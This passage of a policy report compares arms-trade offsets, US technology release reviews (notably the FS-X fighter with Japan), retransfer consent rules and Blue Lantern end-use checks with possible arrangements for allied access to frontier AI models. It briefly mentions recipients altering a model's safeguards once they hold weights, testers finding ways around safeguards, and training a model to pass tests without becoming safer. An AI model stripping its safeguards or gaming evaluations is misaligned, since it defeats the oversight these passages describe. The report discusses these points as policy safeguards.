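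The law is less strict than it first appears, because the president may approve exceptions. Hobbs notes that the bureau's reports have omitted this exception clause since 2008, and finds cases in which officials helped with offsets. Lockheed Martin, for example, had promised South Korea military satellite launches as an offset for the country's purchase of F-35 fighters, then threatened in 2015 to default. American agencies mediated, and the company met the obligation in 2020 using SpaceX rockets.

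South Korea has some of the firmer rules, requiring offsets worth at least half the contract on purchases between $10 million and $100 million. In March 2025 the US Trade Representative complained in its annual report on foreign trade barriers that South Korea was using the program to favor its own defense technology over foreign products. Such complaints have achieved little so far. An American interagency group has consulted foreign governments since 2018 on limiting the harm from offsets, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Military Exports* still finds them nearly universal on large purchases.

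Buyers have several reasons to keep demanding offsets. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists jobs, technology and relief from the economic burden of a large foreign purchase. Politicians can also use offsets to support local firms without asking voters for an open subsidy. According to Transparency International U.S., Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted their own arms production because they doubted that the United States would honor its security guarantees. Allies that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days could draw a similar conclusion about AI.

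Sellers add the cost of offsets to the price of the weapon, and a former director of the UAE's offset program said that anyone who looked for that cost in a procurement would not find it. Hobbs reports that a weapon and an offset together often cost more than the two would separately. The best argument for paying more is that some offsets can't be bought separately. For example, a company may refuse to license its repair technology until an order worth billions depends on the license.

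A buyer can also waste its leverage. When Poland was negotiating to buy F-16s, the offices of its president and prime minister pushed for favorite projects and sought benefits for their own districts. A government bargaining over AI data centers will face the same temptation, because each data center must be built in some district.

### Who compensates whom in AI deals

Few allies have this much bargaining power over frontier AI. A defense ministry buys fighters in one contract worth billions, but a country's banks, hospitals and government offices buy access to AI models separately, often by the month. No single purchase is large enough to carry an offset obligation. Arms buyers also benefit from competition among sellers in different countries, whereas the leading AI companies are mostly American and answer to the same government. The large AI deals have therefore been about data centers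 and chips.

A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for sale abroad. A package includes chips, data center equipment, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and other financing. The bureau classes loans and guarantees as offsets when a defense company arranges them to satisfy a buyer. In the AI program, the U.S. government offers them on its own initiative to help American companies win customers.

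The buyer may get cheaper financing, but the American companies owe it nothing beyond the package. Each proposal must explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, which is probably the buyer's best chance to ask for local ownership or work. The order does not guarantee foreign customers continued access to the models, and the companies must still comply with export controls.

In May 2025, OpenAI made its own offer to foreign governments, called OpenAI for Countries. It proposed to help build data centers in partner countries, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and raise money for local start-ups. An arms company might offer a similar start-up fund as an indirect offset. In return, OpenAI wanted partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data center program, which began in the United States. Each side would compensate the other, and whether a country gained more than it gave would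 depend on the terms of its investment.

The Gulf deals go further in having the buyer invest in the seller's country. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a campus of AI data centers there, planned to eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. According to the White House, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as its own. This is equivalent to an offset obligation of at least 100 percent, owed by the buyer and measured in computing capacity instead of price. The Saudi company DataVolt also planned to invest $20 billion in data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States.

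This is an offset in reverse. The UAE has long required arms companies to invest in its economy, and it has now accepted a similar duty to invest in the American economy. The US government has not formally broken its policy against offsets, because the 1992 law covers only what American firms provide when they sell defense goods to foreign governments.

The investment costs the UAE less than the amount invested, for the same reason that $400 million of purchases did not cost the aircraft seller $400 million. The UAE will own assets in the United States that can earn a return, and it might have invested some of the money there anyway.

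Enforcement favors the United States. The White House's public summary gave no deadline or penalty for the Emirati investments, but American officials hardly need a penalty clause because the UAE needs export licenses for its chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirati company G42, and the same number to Saudi Arabia's Humain. The department can approve the next batch more slowly if the investments lag. The UAE has no comparable leverage over the United States once it has put its money into American buildings.

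Having chips also doesn't guarantee access to a frontier model. A country with its own data center can run any model whose weights it holds, and can rent out the computing power. But even a campus full of Nvidia chips would not have given Abu Dhabi access to Fable 5 during the June 2026 cutoff.

The policy researcher Anton Leicht has proposed a "compute for access" exchange, in which an ally would help supply the computing power that American AI companies need and would get assured access to their models in return. The limited supply of computing power is an obstacle to providing that access, and an ally that contributes capacity is easier to serve.

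| Arrangement | What the foreign partner receives | What it gives beyond the purchase price | Who compensates whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms offset | Local work, technology or investment | Nothing | The seller compensates the buyer's country |
| American AI Exports Program | Possibly cheaper financing | Nothing required by the order | The US government supports the sale |
| OpenAI for Countries | Local data centers, adapted services, help for start-ups | Investment in Stargate | Each compensates the other |
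| UAE data center deal | A route to advanced chips | Investment in American data centers of at least equal capacity | The buyer compensates the seller's country |
| Compute for access | Assured access to models | Computing capacity | The ally pays for assurance |

In a compute-for-access deal, an ally would provide a lasting asset, a data center that takes years to build and pay for, in return for access that Washington can cut off within a day. The company wants the computing power, but the US government can forbid the access. An ally would therefore need both to sign, or at least a written commitment from the US government alongside the company's contract.

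The ally also has more leverage if the data center is in its own territory, because it can withhold the capacity or rent it to someone else when access stops. If the data center is in Texas, the ally can complain as an investor but has no capacity to withhold. Offset agreements suggest that the ally could protect itself by delivering in stages, making each new block of capacity available only after a further period of uninterrupted access.

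### What an ally could reasonably ask for

**Local data centers** are the easiest request for an American company to grant because it often needs the capacity anyway, which is also a reason for governments not to give much in return. Arms buyers can end up granting offset credit for orders the seller would have placed without any obligation, and a government that offers cheap land and electricity for a data center runs the same risk. It should first find out what the company was already planning to build. A local data center can keep sensitive data in the country and answer users faster, but most of the money goes on imported chips, and the building employs far fewer people once construction ends. It protects local users' access only if the contract reserves some of the capacity for them.

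Guaranteed capacity would be worth more to most allies. A company could promise a country's hospitals and ministries a fixed amount of computing each month, with priority over ordinary customers in a shortage. It is easy to check whether the service was available, but hard to measure the value of transferred technology. The contract could set a penalty for each day of interruption, high enough to deter the company from selling the capacity to a better-paying customer.

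A company cannot promise to disobey its own government, and no sensible company would agree to pay damages whenever the Commerce Department issued an export order. Its guarantee can cover shortages and commercial decisions, but only the US government can offer protection against an export order, by providing notice, a transition period or an exemption for named users. Without that protection, the guarantee would have failed in June 2026, when allies needed it.

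Training is a modest request with good precedent. Arms buyers have attached multipliers above one to about a third of training transactions, a larger share than for any other kind of transaction. For AI, an ally's engineers could work with a developer to learn how to adapt models, test them and defend them against misuse. The developer would not have to hand over weights. The ally should specify who will be trained and what they should learn to do, since hours of instruction are easy to provide but may teach little. The record of licensed production shows that whether such skills last depends on the conditions trainees return to at home.

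A share of research is the hardest thing for an ally to get. The bureau's definition of technology transfer includes research carried out abroad, so an AI company could open a laboratory in an allied country and count it toward an obligation. But that laboratory may do peripheral work. Defense companies are reluctant to trade away cutting-edge technology, and AI companies will be more reluctant to share their methods of training frontier models. An ally that asks for those methods will probably receive something older, credited toward the obligation at a generous value.

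An ally has a better chance of joining research to which it can contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, and an agreement could give such a body computing power, early access to models and the right to publish its results. Other countries could offer medical data, expertise in their own languages or test sites for industrial AI. In return, they would take part in the research rather than receive the methods for building the models, somewhat as partners joined the F-35 program by paying part of its development costs.

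## Deciding which know-how to release and which to withhold

An arms company can promise technology as an offset, but it can deliver only what its own government agrees to release. For government-to-government sales, American officials decide what to release through reviews called technology release, which covers equipment containing sensitive technology, and foreign disclosure, which covers sensitive information such as a classified briefing.

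### How a request moves through the review

GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes how a request for American military technology is reviewed. Suppose an ally wants a fighter with stealth features, night vision and satellite navigation. It sends a formal letter, or just an email, to American officials at the embassy, and the request goes to the military service that owns the technology. The service assigns a specialist, often called a foreign disclosure officer, who looks for a policy or an earlier decision that allows the technology's release to that country. If there is one, the officer forwards the request to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency for final approval.

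If no existing policy covers the request, the service can refuse it, write a new policy if it has the authority, or send the case to committees that each control one kind of technology. The fighter might need approval from three of them. If it involves classified military information that the country may not normally receive, it also needs an exception from the National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members come from the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A refusal by any one committee blocks the request. Officials then often look for a version they can approve, for example by substituting a different radio.

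About 7,000 sales go through this review each year. One official estimated that more than 70 percent continue existing sales, such as an update to something the ally already has, and pass review on the basis of precedent. Searching for a precedent can take from a few days to a year. Officials said delays at this stage affect fewer than 10 percent of requests, mostly those for new technology. The National Disclosure Policy Committee has 10 days to decide on an exception, but some other committees have no deadline.

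After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, officials took only weeks to finish some reviews that would normally have taken a year, and finished others within hours. They did it by working overtime and setting aside other requests, so other buyers waited longer.

All these figures are officials' estimates, which GAO did not independently check. The Pentagon had no common way to measure how long reviews take, so an ally has little evidence for or against the Pentagon's claim that the system generally works well. An ally may also never learn why it is waiting, because the reason can be so highly classified that even the officer handling the request is not allowed to know it.

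No single office is in charge, and officials called the process "hydra-headed". The Pentagon proposed reforms to Congress in December 2024, and an executive order in April 2025 gave the Pentagon authority to make the services and committees carry out some of them. Work on a list of 33 action items began in November 2025. Officials had completed 26 by May 2026 and expected to finish the rest by November 2026. The reforms include common performance measures and a board of senior officials to deal with stuck cases. Some of the proposed reforms only require sending a memo, so the number completed is a poor measure of whether allies now get faster answers. Staffing may matter more. The Navy alone had estimated that it was short of 126 full-time employees for this work.

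The Pentagon also writes some policies before anyone makes a request. These "anticipatory policies" set out how to review a particular technology for a group of likely recipients, so officials have a starting point when one of them asks.

### The license agreement

A company that wants to share know-how directly needs the State Department to approve its agreement with the foreign firm. The department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations define two main types of agreement. A manufacturing license agreement allows the foreign firm to make a defense item abroad. A technical assistance agreement covers technical data and services, such as engineering advice, but not the right to manufacture. Some close allies have standing exemptions from parts of this licensing.

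Under the regulations, both types of agreement must state that they cannot take effect until the State Department approves them, that they are subject to American law, and that the US government accepts no liability if the technology infringes a patent. They must also require authorization for any retransfer. The clauses about the US government still bind the parties after the agreement ends, so a recipient cannot escape the restrictions by letting the contract expire. A manufacturing license must also limit where the recipient may sell the product and require an annual report of sales.

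These clauses protect the supplying state without entitling the recipient to any particular drawing or program. Officials can go on deciding what to release for years after both firms have signed. The FS-X fighter is the best-documented example, because Congress required GAO to keep reporting on it.

### How Japan came to develop the FS-X from the F-16

In 1985 the research arm of Japan's defense agency announced that Japan could develop an advanced fighter on its own, except for the engine, for about $1 billion. The Pentagon would have preferred to sell Japan an American fighter but thought a sale very unlikely, so it proposed joint development. Japan agreed in 1987 to base the aircraft on the F-16, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in November 1988. Japan would pay for everything and lead the program, with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as the main contractor. American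 firms would get 40 percent of the development budget.

GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990) found that the Pentagon had barely consulted the Commerce Department, although a new law required it to. Commerce officials received a brief presentation when negotiations were nearly over, and the Pentagon at first refused to give them a copy of the memorandum. Members of Congress then objected that the United States was helping an economic rival build up its aircraft industry. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review by several departments, and in April 1989 Japan accepted further conditions, including an American share of about 40 percent of any production work. Congress tried to add its own conditions, but Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

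General Dynamics, which made the F-16, signed a license and technical assistance agreement with Mitsubishi in January 1989. It agreed to supply and explain technical data and to advise on the design in return for a $60 million fee and a large share of the work. The two companies then disagreed about who could use Japanese technology and at what price, and the Air Force stopped sending F-16 data to Japan until the governments settled the dispute in February 1990.

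### What the United States withheld

Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Turkey had received the data needed to build, fly and maintain the F-16. Japan needed more because it planned to modify the aircraft. The United States therefore agreed to release some design data, such as wind tunnel results, but the Pentagon and the Commerce Department drew up a list of sensitive data to withhold.

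| Part of the F-16 | What Japan could have | What the United States withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Production drawings and some design data | Sensitive design data |
| Fire-control computer, which helps the pilot aim weapons | Edited source code | The methods behind the code |
| Flight-control computer, which keeps the aircraft stable | Finished software, if General Dynamics wrote it | The source code and any real part in writing it |
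| Engine | Complete engines and the data to install them | Design and manufacturing data |
| Radar, radios and navigation | Data on how they communicate with other systems | Almost everything else |

Reviewers can divide up a technology, as they did with the two computers. Commerce wanted to withhold all the fire-control source code, while the Pentagon wanted to release parts of it so that Japan could develop its own mission computer. The National Security Council sided with the Pentagon. Engineers edited the code to give Japan what the Pentagon called the "know what" but not the "know why," so Japan could see what the software did but not how its designers had arrived at it.

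The United States had never given any country the source code for the flight-control computer. It offered to have General Dynamics write the FS-X version in Texas and deliver it as object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which reveal little about the programmers' methods. A few Japanese engineers could watch, but Japan decided to write the software itself.

The United States refused to give Japan the F-16's flight-control source code, so Japan had to write its own for the FS-X, a fighter based on the F-16. This was a serious risk because the aircraft could not fly safely without the software. American officials doubted that Japan could write it and offered to test it on American aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly said they needed no help. The first prototype flew in 1995, about two years later than first planned. The refusal kept the American code secret, but Japan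 learned to write flight-control software itself.

### Reviewing 10,550 documents

The Air Force wrote a letter setting out which data officials could release to Japan, and its F-16 office in Ohio checked the aircraft's technical documents against it one by one. By May 1991, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992), the office had cleared 9,752 of the 10,550 documents in full and 251 in modified form, refused 540, and not yet reviewed the other seven. Japan could therefore have about 95 percent of the documents, but some 7,900 of the 10,550 were routine drawings, and the most valuable information was in the small part that Japan did not get.

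Mitsubishi asked the office to reconsider 251 refusals. The office released 51 of the documents at least in part, mostly because circumstances had changed. For example, Japan had chosen its engine supplier, which made certain engine reports relevant. Mitsubishi then resubmitted requests relating to 24 documents. It got full or modified versions of three, substitute data for 13 and nothing for eight, some of which it later requested again.

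Documents were easier to control than conversations. General Dynamics engineers in Nagoya worked alongside Mitsubishi's and had to explain the F-16 without revealing too much. At the company's plant in Texas, the joint team was to work in a separate area, wear distinctive badges and use a library of approved documents. In 1990, a few engineers in Japan answered 20 technical questions without first sending their answers to the Air Force for review. Officials found nothing sensitive in the answers, but the engineers complained that the reviews kept them from helping Japan on time.

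From September 1992 the Air Force let the company release certain new data it produced for the FS-X. Officials trained and tested its engineers, told them to be cautious, and collected regular reports on what they had sent. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that by February 1994 the company and the Air Force had released 1,456 documents containing such data, modified 12 and withheld 26. GAO checked a sample of the decisions and found no violations. Most of the new data came from material the United States had already released or Japan had supplied, so this success does not prove that a company can be trusted with harder decisions.

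The weakest controls were outside the F-16 office. By March 1994 the State Department had issued at least 518 export licenses for other American firms to supply the program, up from 75 three years earlier. The department approved one very sensitive item without consulting the Pentagon, and officials had to stop the shipment at a port. Commerce told the Pentagon very little about the exports it licensed, so Japan could have obtained technology through one department after another had refused to release it.

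### Rising costs and the American share

In 1987 Japan estimated that development would cost 165 billion yen, or $1.1 billion. By early 1991 US Air Force estimates had reached 280 billion yen, or $1.9 billion, about 70 percent more. Lorell and Lowell put the increase at more than 100 percent.

The first cost estimate for Japan's F-16-based fighter was never realistic. It came mainly from a General Dynamics marketing proposal for two prototypes, developed in the United States in three and a half years with few changes to the F-16. Japan instead planned six prototypes, developed them largely at home, and gave the aircraft a longer body and a wing 25 percent larger. Japanese officials later blamed the cost increase on American refusals to share technology, but at the time they told GAO that the flight-control software would cost little compared with the whole program. They had not finished writing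 the software and may have been too optimistic, but the design changes are still a better explanation for most of the increase.

American companies gained from the higher costs because they were entitled to 40 percent of the budget. Their development work was worth $480 million in the first agreements and eventually about $1.2 billion. Much of the increase came from the yen's rise against the dollar. Forty percent of 280 billion yen is about $770 million at 145 yen to the dollar, the rate GAO used in 1992, but $1.12 billion at 100 yen. Over 200 American firms won contracts directly from Japan, although about 90 percent of the money went to three of them.

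For production, the two governments replaced the moving percentage with a list of parts that Japan would buy from American firms. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) estimates that this work would be worth $4.1 billion if Japan built all 130 planned aircraft, which it had renamed the F-2. The list made it easy to check who got each contract, but the Air Force no longer planned to track the payments, so it would not know whether American firms received 40 percent.

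### Flowback and the dispute over derived technology

The United States also wanted technology in return. Flowback is the return to the supplier of improvements that the recipient makes to shared technology. Under the FS-X agreements, Japan had to give the United States, free of charge, any technology essentially derived from American data. The United States could also obtain technology that Japan had developed by itself, but had to pay for it.

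Whether the United States had to pay for a technology depended on where it came from, which was hard to establish after Japan had spent decades building American aircraft. The governments agreed at the outset that four systems were Japanese: the radar, the electronic warfare system, the navigation system and the mission computer's hardware. In February 1993 the United States accepted that a radar-absorbing material was also Japanese, giving up its claim to free access. It did so mainly because the Pentagon's records showed no American exports of such material to Japan. GAO then found two Commerce Department licenses for such exports and an American company that had shipped the material to Japan at least twice.

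In December 1993 Japan asked to reclassify 12 more items, including the flight-control software, which it had written because it could not have the American version. The United States accepted four of the 12 in September 1994. During the dispute, Japan held back data on some of the contested items, although American officials insisted that everything counted as derived until both governments agreed otherwise. The two governments had still not settled the dispute in early 1997, after the aircraft had flown.

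The two sides also disagreed about who could use the technology. The agreements let the Pentagon use derived technology for defense purposes. American officials took this to mean they could pass it to companies outside the program, while Japanese firms feared that their trade secrets would reach competitors.

The United States made poor use of what it did receive. Thousands of documents arrived, but the Pentagon shared few with industry. It sent a report on the Japanese radar to ten American companies. One of them was discussing a joint venture with the radar's maker but had no record of receiving the report, which had probably gone to a small branch office, addressed to someone who had retired. GAO recommended that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, set up a task force to evaluate the technology. The board decided it was not the right body for this, and GAO closed the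 recommendation as not implemented.

### What each side gained

The United States gained mostly work from the program, and little useful technology from the flowback clauses that both governments had spent years negotiating. American negotiators had been ready to abandon the program unless American workers made some of the wings, whose composite parts Japan planned to bond together in an oven instead of bolting. By 1997 the Air Force and its contractors generally considered the wing and the radar too expensive to produce. Lockheed, which had bought General Dynamics' fighter business, applied some tooling techniques from the program to research on a future American strike aircraft.

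Japan gained experience in designing a modern fighter and making its systems work together, which licensed production had not given it. The Pentagon thought the United States had contributed less to this than GAO implied. GAO replied that a number of experts believed Japan had gained technology that would otherwise have taken considerable time and money to acquire.

*Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a RAND history of the program, argues that American policy worked against itself. The Pentagon wanted to give Japan enough F-16 data to stop it from developing its own fighter. Congress and the Commerce Department restricted the data, which encouraged Japan to develop more of the aircraft itself. Japan ended up with an almost new fighter, broadly based on the F-16.

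Japan's choice of suppliers partly supports this argument. The United States agreed to let Japan make 22 American parts under license, and Japan chose American firms for 19 of them. The United States offered another 74 parts only as finished products, and Japan chose American firms for 48. A Pentagon official said that Japan generally bought American when some technology came with the part. But the 22 parts included simple items such as a windshield and a fuel tank, which may also explain the difference. Lorell also writes that Japanese engineers wanted to change the F-16 as much as possible from the start, so a more generous release policy might have slowed them down without stopping them. South Korea later responded similarly when it was refused fighter technology.

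### A release review for AI

No comparable review exists for frontier models. In its letter of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department treated every foreign user and every use alike. In a release review, officials would instead determine what a particular ally needs and the least they could share to meet that need. Suppose an allied cybersecurity agency wants to use a frontier model to find flaws in the software that runs its country's power grid.

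**Hosted access** should usually be enough, and reviewers could approve it quickly. It resembles the American offer of finished flight-control software because the agency can use the model without learning how the developer made it. It is also easier to reverse. Reviewers would mainly decide who may use the model, which safeguards apply, and how the provider will detect distillation attempts.

Using precedent requires more care here than in arms sales. Anthropic introduced three versions of Mythos within six months in 2026, so a year-long search for precedents would outlast several versions. But automatically extending the old approval to each new version would be risky, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked. An anticipatory policy could solve both problems by tying approval to tested abilities instead of a model's name. The agency would keep its access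 to new versions as long as their skill at cyberattacks stayed within a set limit, and only a model above that limit would need a new review.

**Fine-tuning** calls for a decision in two stages. The agency might want to train the model further on its grid's software and on records of past attacks. An official could read an F-16 drawing before releasing it, but a fine-tuned model does not yet exist when the ally asks for it. Reviewers could first approve the training data and the purpose, then have the provider test the fine-tuned model before the agency uses it. The test should check whether the model has gained dangerous abilities and whether it still refuses the requests that the original refused.

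A refusal at this level would protect little if the agency could fine-tune another model with public weights. That model might be worse, but the Americans would no longer see how the agency was using it.

Releasing model weights to a secured allied data center is much harder to approve. The Air Force could release 95 percent of the F-16 documents and withhold the rest. Nobody can yet separate a model's sensitive weights from its harmless ones, so reviewers would have to release all of them or offer a less capable model. Like object code, weights can be run without revealing how the developer produced them, but they are easier to modify, so a recipient could easily alter the model's safeguards.

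The agency might still have a good case if it needs the model during an attack that cuts its connection to the United States. Reviewers could require that American staff run the machines, that the weights stay encrypted except while in use, and that the building's outgoing connections be too slow to copy them quickly. They should also ask who holds the encryption keys. If the provider does, the ally still has only hosted access, though from servers in its own country. Its data stays there and the service may survive a broken cable, but the provider can still obey an American order to shut it down. If the ally holds the keys, it has the model itself, however strong the other safeguards are. Giving the ally the keys should therefore require an exception from senior officials of several departments, as releasing classified military information sometimes does.

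**Training methods** are the equivalent of the flight-control source code, and reviewers would probably refuse to release the most important ones. Removing the explanations would help less than it did with the fire-control software, because people can follow a training recipe without knowing why it works. Much of the rest is know-how that engineers pass on in conversation, which the FS-X engineers found hard to keep within approved limits. Methods for testing models and protecting them from theft would be safer to release, and the grid agency needs them more.

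The drawbacks of withholding know-how depend on what the ally can do without help. Japan had an experienced aircraft industry and a government willing to pay, so withholding the source code delayed it but also led it to learn to manage without American help. Few allies could train a frontier model at short notice. Withholding training methods from most of them will preserve the American lead for longer, but a country with good AI researchers and enough computing power may learn to do the work itself, as Japan did.

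| Level of access | Closest FS-X decision | Likely result of a review | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Offer of finished flight-control software | Approval under a policy written in advance | Provider checks users and watches for distillation |
| Fine-tuning | Edited fire-control code, with American help | Approval case by case | Provider tests the tuned model before the ally uses it |
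| Weights in a secured allied data center | None, because the F-16 data could be divided | Refusal, unless senior officials grant an exception | Provider keeps the encryption keys |
| Training methods | Refusal of flight-control source code | Refusal of core methods; release of testing and security methods | Reviewers approve topics and documents in advance |

Government reviewers could not handle every request for hosted access. They could train the developer's staff to approve routine requests, on condition that the developer reports its decisions, as the Air Force did with General Dynamics. Because an AI company earns money by approving requests, officials should also check a sample of its decisions. Above all, the departments would need to share one record of decisions. Otherwise an ally that the Pentagon has refused could try again at Commerce, or Commerce could send a letter cutting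 off access that the Pentagon had approved.

### Who would own what comes back

Allies that use a model will learn things its developer wants to know. The FS-X rule, under which the ally returns derived technology for free and charges for everything else, is a reasonable starting point, but it would need changes for test results, data and improvements.

Test results are the most useful form of flowback. When Britain's AI Security Institute finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs to know immediately. The institute should report such flaws free of charge, because both sides benefit when they are fixed, but it should own its results and be free to warn its own government. It should also keep some test questions secret, since a developer that has them could train a model to pass the test without making the model safer. Developers can use these reports more easily than the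 Pentagon could use the Japanese wing, because they can often fix a flaw by changing software rather than building a new factory.

An ally's data should remain its own. Suppose a health ministry has a company fine-tune its model on patient records. The tuned weights combine the company's model with the ministry's data, and the company could claim them as an improvement to its technology under a literal version of the FS-X rule. But models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so using these weights for other customers could expose patients' information. A better rule would let the company keep the tuned weights on its machines but require it to use them only for the ministry and delete them when the contract ends. If the company wants to train its general models on the records, it should have to ask the ministry and pay.

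Other improvements raise the question that Japan and the United States could not settle, which is what counts as derived. A practical test is whether the improvement would still work with another company's model. If engineers at the grid agency wrote a program that divides a large search for software flaws into small tasks for the model, it would pass this test, so the agency should own it and could sell it. Adjustments that work only with the provider's weights would count as derived. The test fails for distilled models, because they run without the original model they learned from. The agreement would have to name them explicitly and either forbid them or treat them as derived.

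The governments should also decide in advance what happens while they disagree. Japan and the United States argued about the 12 items for more than three years, and frontier models do not stay at the frontier that long. An agreement could list the obvious cases by name, as the F-2 production agreement listed parts, and require each side to record what it contributed. For anything else, it could set a deadline of perhaps 60 days for settling the dispute. Until then, the developer would be allowed to use the disputed work to fix safety problems but not to improve its products.

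Finally, an ally should ask who else will see what it sends back. A British report on a flaw in an Anthropic model could help OpenAI protect its models, but it could help a careless recipient attack Anthropic's. Japanese firms had a similar worry about their wing data. The ally could let the US government share the general lesson with other developers at once, but the working details only after the affected company has fixed the flaw.

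## Preventing onward transfer and checking end use

A buyer of missiles could pass them, or the drawings for them, to a country the supplier would have refused. Arms suppliers therefore make buyers promise not to retransfer anything without the supplier's consent, and send officials to check that they keep the promise. An ally that reports a flaw in an American AI model will similarly want to know who else sees the report.

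### The consent rule

Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, codified as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, sets the American rule for government-to-government sales. A buying government must agree not to give the weapon to anyone outside that government, or use it for a purpose other than the agreed one, without the US president's consent. It must also guard the weapon about as well as the United States would.

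The president may consent to a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the weapon to the new recipient. For the most important equipment, either the first owner must make it unusable for military purposes or the new recipient must promise in writing not to pass it on without American consent. Congress can also block the most valuable transfers. It has 15 days to do so if the recipient is a NATO member, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea, and 30 days for any other country.

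Commercial sales come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* bars anyone from moving a defense item to a user, use or country not listed on the export license without written approval from the State Department. The exporter must put a warning on the invoice that the buyer may not pass on the items "either in their original form or after being incorporated into other items". For classified items and significant military equipment, the exporter, the foreign buyer and the final user must all sign a non-transfer certificate (form DSP-83). If the final user is a private company, the State Department can require that company's government to sign too.

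The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires a foreign firm that receives American technical data to get Washington's consent before transferring the data or any defense item it makes from them. A Japanese company that builds a defense part from American drawings must get consent before selling the part abroad, even if no American worked on it.

Suppose a German company builds an armored vehicle with an American radio inside. If the Norwegian government buys the vehicle, the seller usually only has to notify the State Department within 30 days, under an exemption for ordinary components in weapons that go to close allies. If Brazil buys the same vehicle, the seller needs American approval first, however little the radio adds to the price. The Commerce Department's looser rules for goods with both civilian and military uses let foreign products contain some American content without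 a license. Frontier models fall under the Commerce rules, if export law covers them at all, so applying the arms rule to them would tighten the controls they face.

The penalties are weaker for allies that can pay cash. A country that substantially violates its promises can lose American credit and loan guarantees, but Section 3 cuts off cash sales only when a country uses weapons for an unauthorized purpose. A rich ally that passed weapons on could therefore keep buying. Even after misuse, the president can let cash sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security, unless Congress objects. The United States has often relied on wider political pressure instead. It removed Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defense system, though the purchase broke no promise about retransfer.

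### Switzerland and the German ammunition

In 2022 Germany sent Ukraine Gepard anti-aircraft tanks, whose guns fire 35-millimeter rounds. Germany had about 12,400 of these rounds from Switzerland and had promised not to re-export them without Swiss consent. It asked for consent that spring and again in the autumn. The Swiss government refused both times, because Swiss law bars arms exports to countries at war and Swiss neutrality requires the government to treat both sides equally.

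Germany kept its promise and did not send the ammunition, though it badly wanted to and Ukraine needed it to shoot down drones and missiles. The consent rule is easiest to enforce against allies that least need monitoring. Switzerland did not have to inspect German depots or threaten penalties, because the German government respects its contracts and could hardly have cheated while its deliveries to Ukraine were under international scrutiny.

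The refusal also hurt Switzerland as a supplier. In early 2023 Germany ordered 300,000 rounds from the German company Rheinmetall, which set up a new production line in Germany so that the rounds would not need Swiss approval. The first rounds arrived later that year. Before an ally agrees to a similar rule for AI, it should consider which partners it expects to help if they are attacked, and ask the supplier to approve them in advance. That help might include using a model to find flaws in a partner's power grid.

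### Israel's arms sales to China

The United States and Israel disagreed over the sale of weapons that Israel regarded as its own. Israel had agreed to sell China the Phalcon, an airborne radar system that can track many aircraft at long range. The United States feared that China would use the system against American forces near Taiwan. Israel maintained that the radar contained no American technology, but canceled the sale in July 2000 under pressure from the Clinton administration and Congress. It later paid China compensation, reportedly about $350 million.

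A second dispute followed over the Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and destroys radars. Israel had sold Harpies to China in the 1990s, and in 2004 China sent some back to Israel for work. Israel said this was routine maintenance, but the Pentagon believed it was an upgrade and wanted Israel to keep the drones. The Pentagon suspended cooperation with Israel on several projects, including the F-35. In August 2005 the two governments reached an understanding on Israeli arms exports, and Israel passed a stricter export control law in 2007.

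If Israel was right about the technology, the consent rule did not apply to either sale. The United States got its way because Israel depended on it for weapons and money. Israel lost a customer and some freedom to decide its own exports. China had already owned the Harpies for years when the Pentagon objected.

Access to a frontier model could give the United States similar leverage over an ally's own AI industry. Washington might threaten to end a country's access unless a local company stopped selling a product to China, even one built without any American model. A written agreement could not prevent such threats, but it could list which products need consent. The ally could then at least show that a demand went beyond what it had promised.

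### How Blue Lantern works

The State Department checks commercial arms sales through a program called Blue Lantern. GAO's *Export Controls* (2023) describes the procedure. Officials in Washington cable the American embassy in the buyer's country with questions about a particular sale. Embassy staff write to the local government or the company, ideally visit the site, and report back. The Washington officials then close the case as favorable or unfavorable.

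Most checks take place before the State Department issues a license or after the goods arrive. Before licensing, officials confirm that the buyer exists, that it ordered the items, and that the details match the application. After delivery, they confirm that the right party received the items and is using them as agreed. Since 2019 officials have also examined some foreign defense companies bought by other foreign companies, because a trustworthy customer may become less trustworthy under a new owner.

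In fiscal year 2025 the department started checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and found 27 percent of them unfavorable, down from 36 percent in 2024.

| Reason for an unfavorable finding | Cases in fiscal year 2024 | Cases in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
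| Unreliable foreign party or damaging information about it | 27 | 29 |
| Could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 10 | 20 |
| Could not confirm that the foreign party exists | 1 | 9 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The 2025 figures add up to 118, but 27 percent of 350 cases is about 95, so officials presumably gave more than one reason for some findings. Refusal to cooperate was still a factor in more than half of the unfavorable cases. A refusal may hide a diversion, but it may also come from a company that resents the questions or a government that dislikes foreign inspectors.

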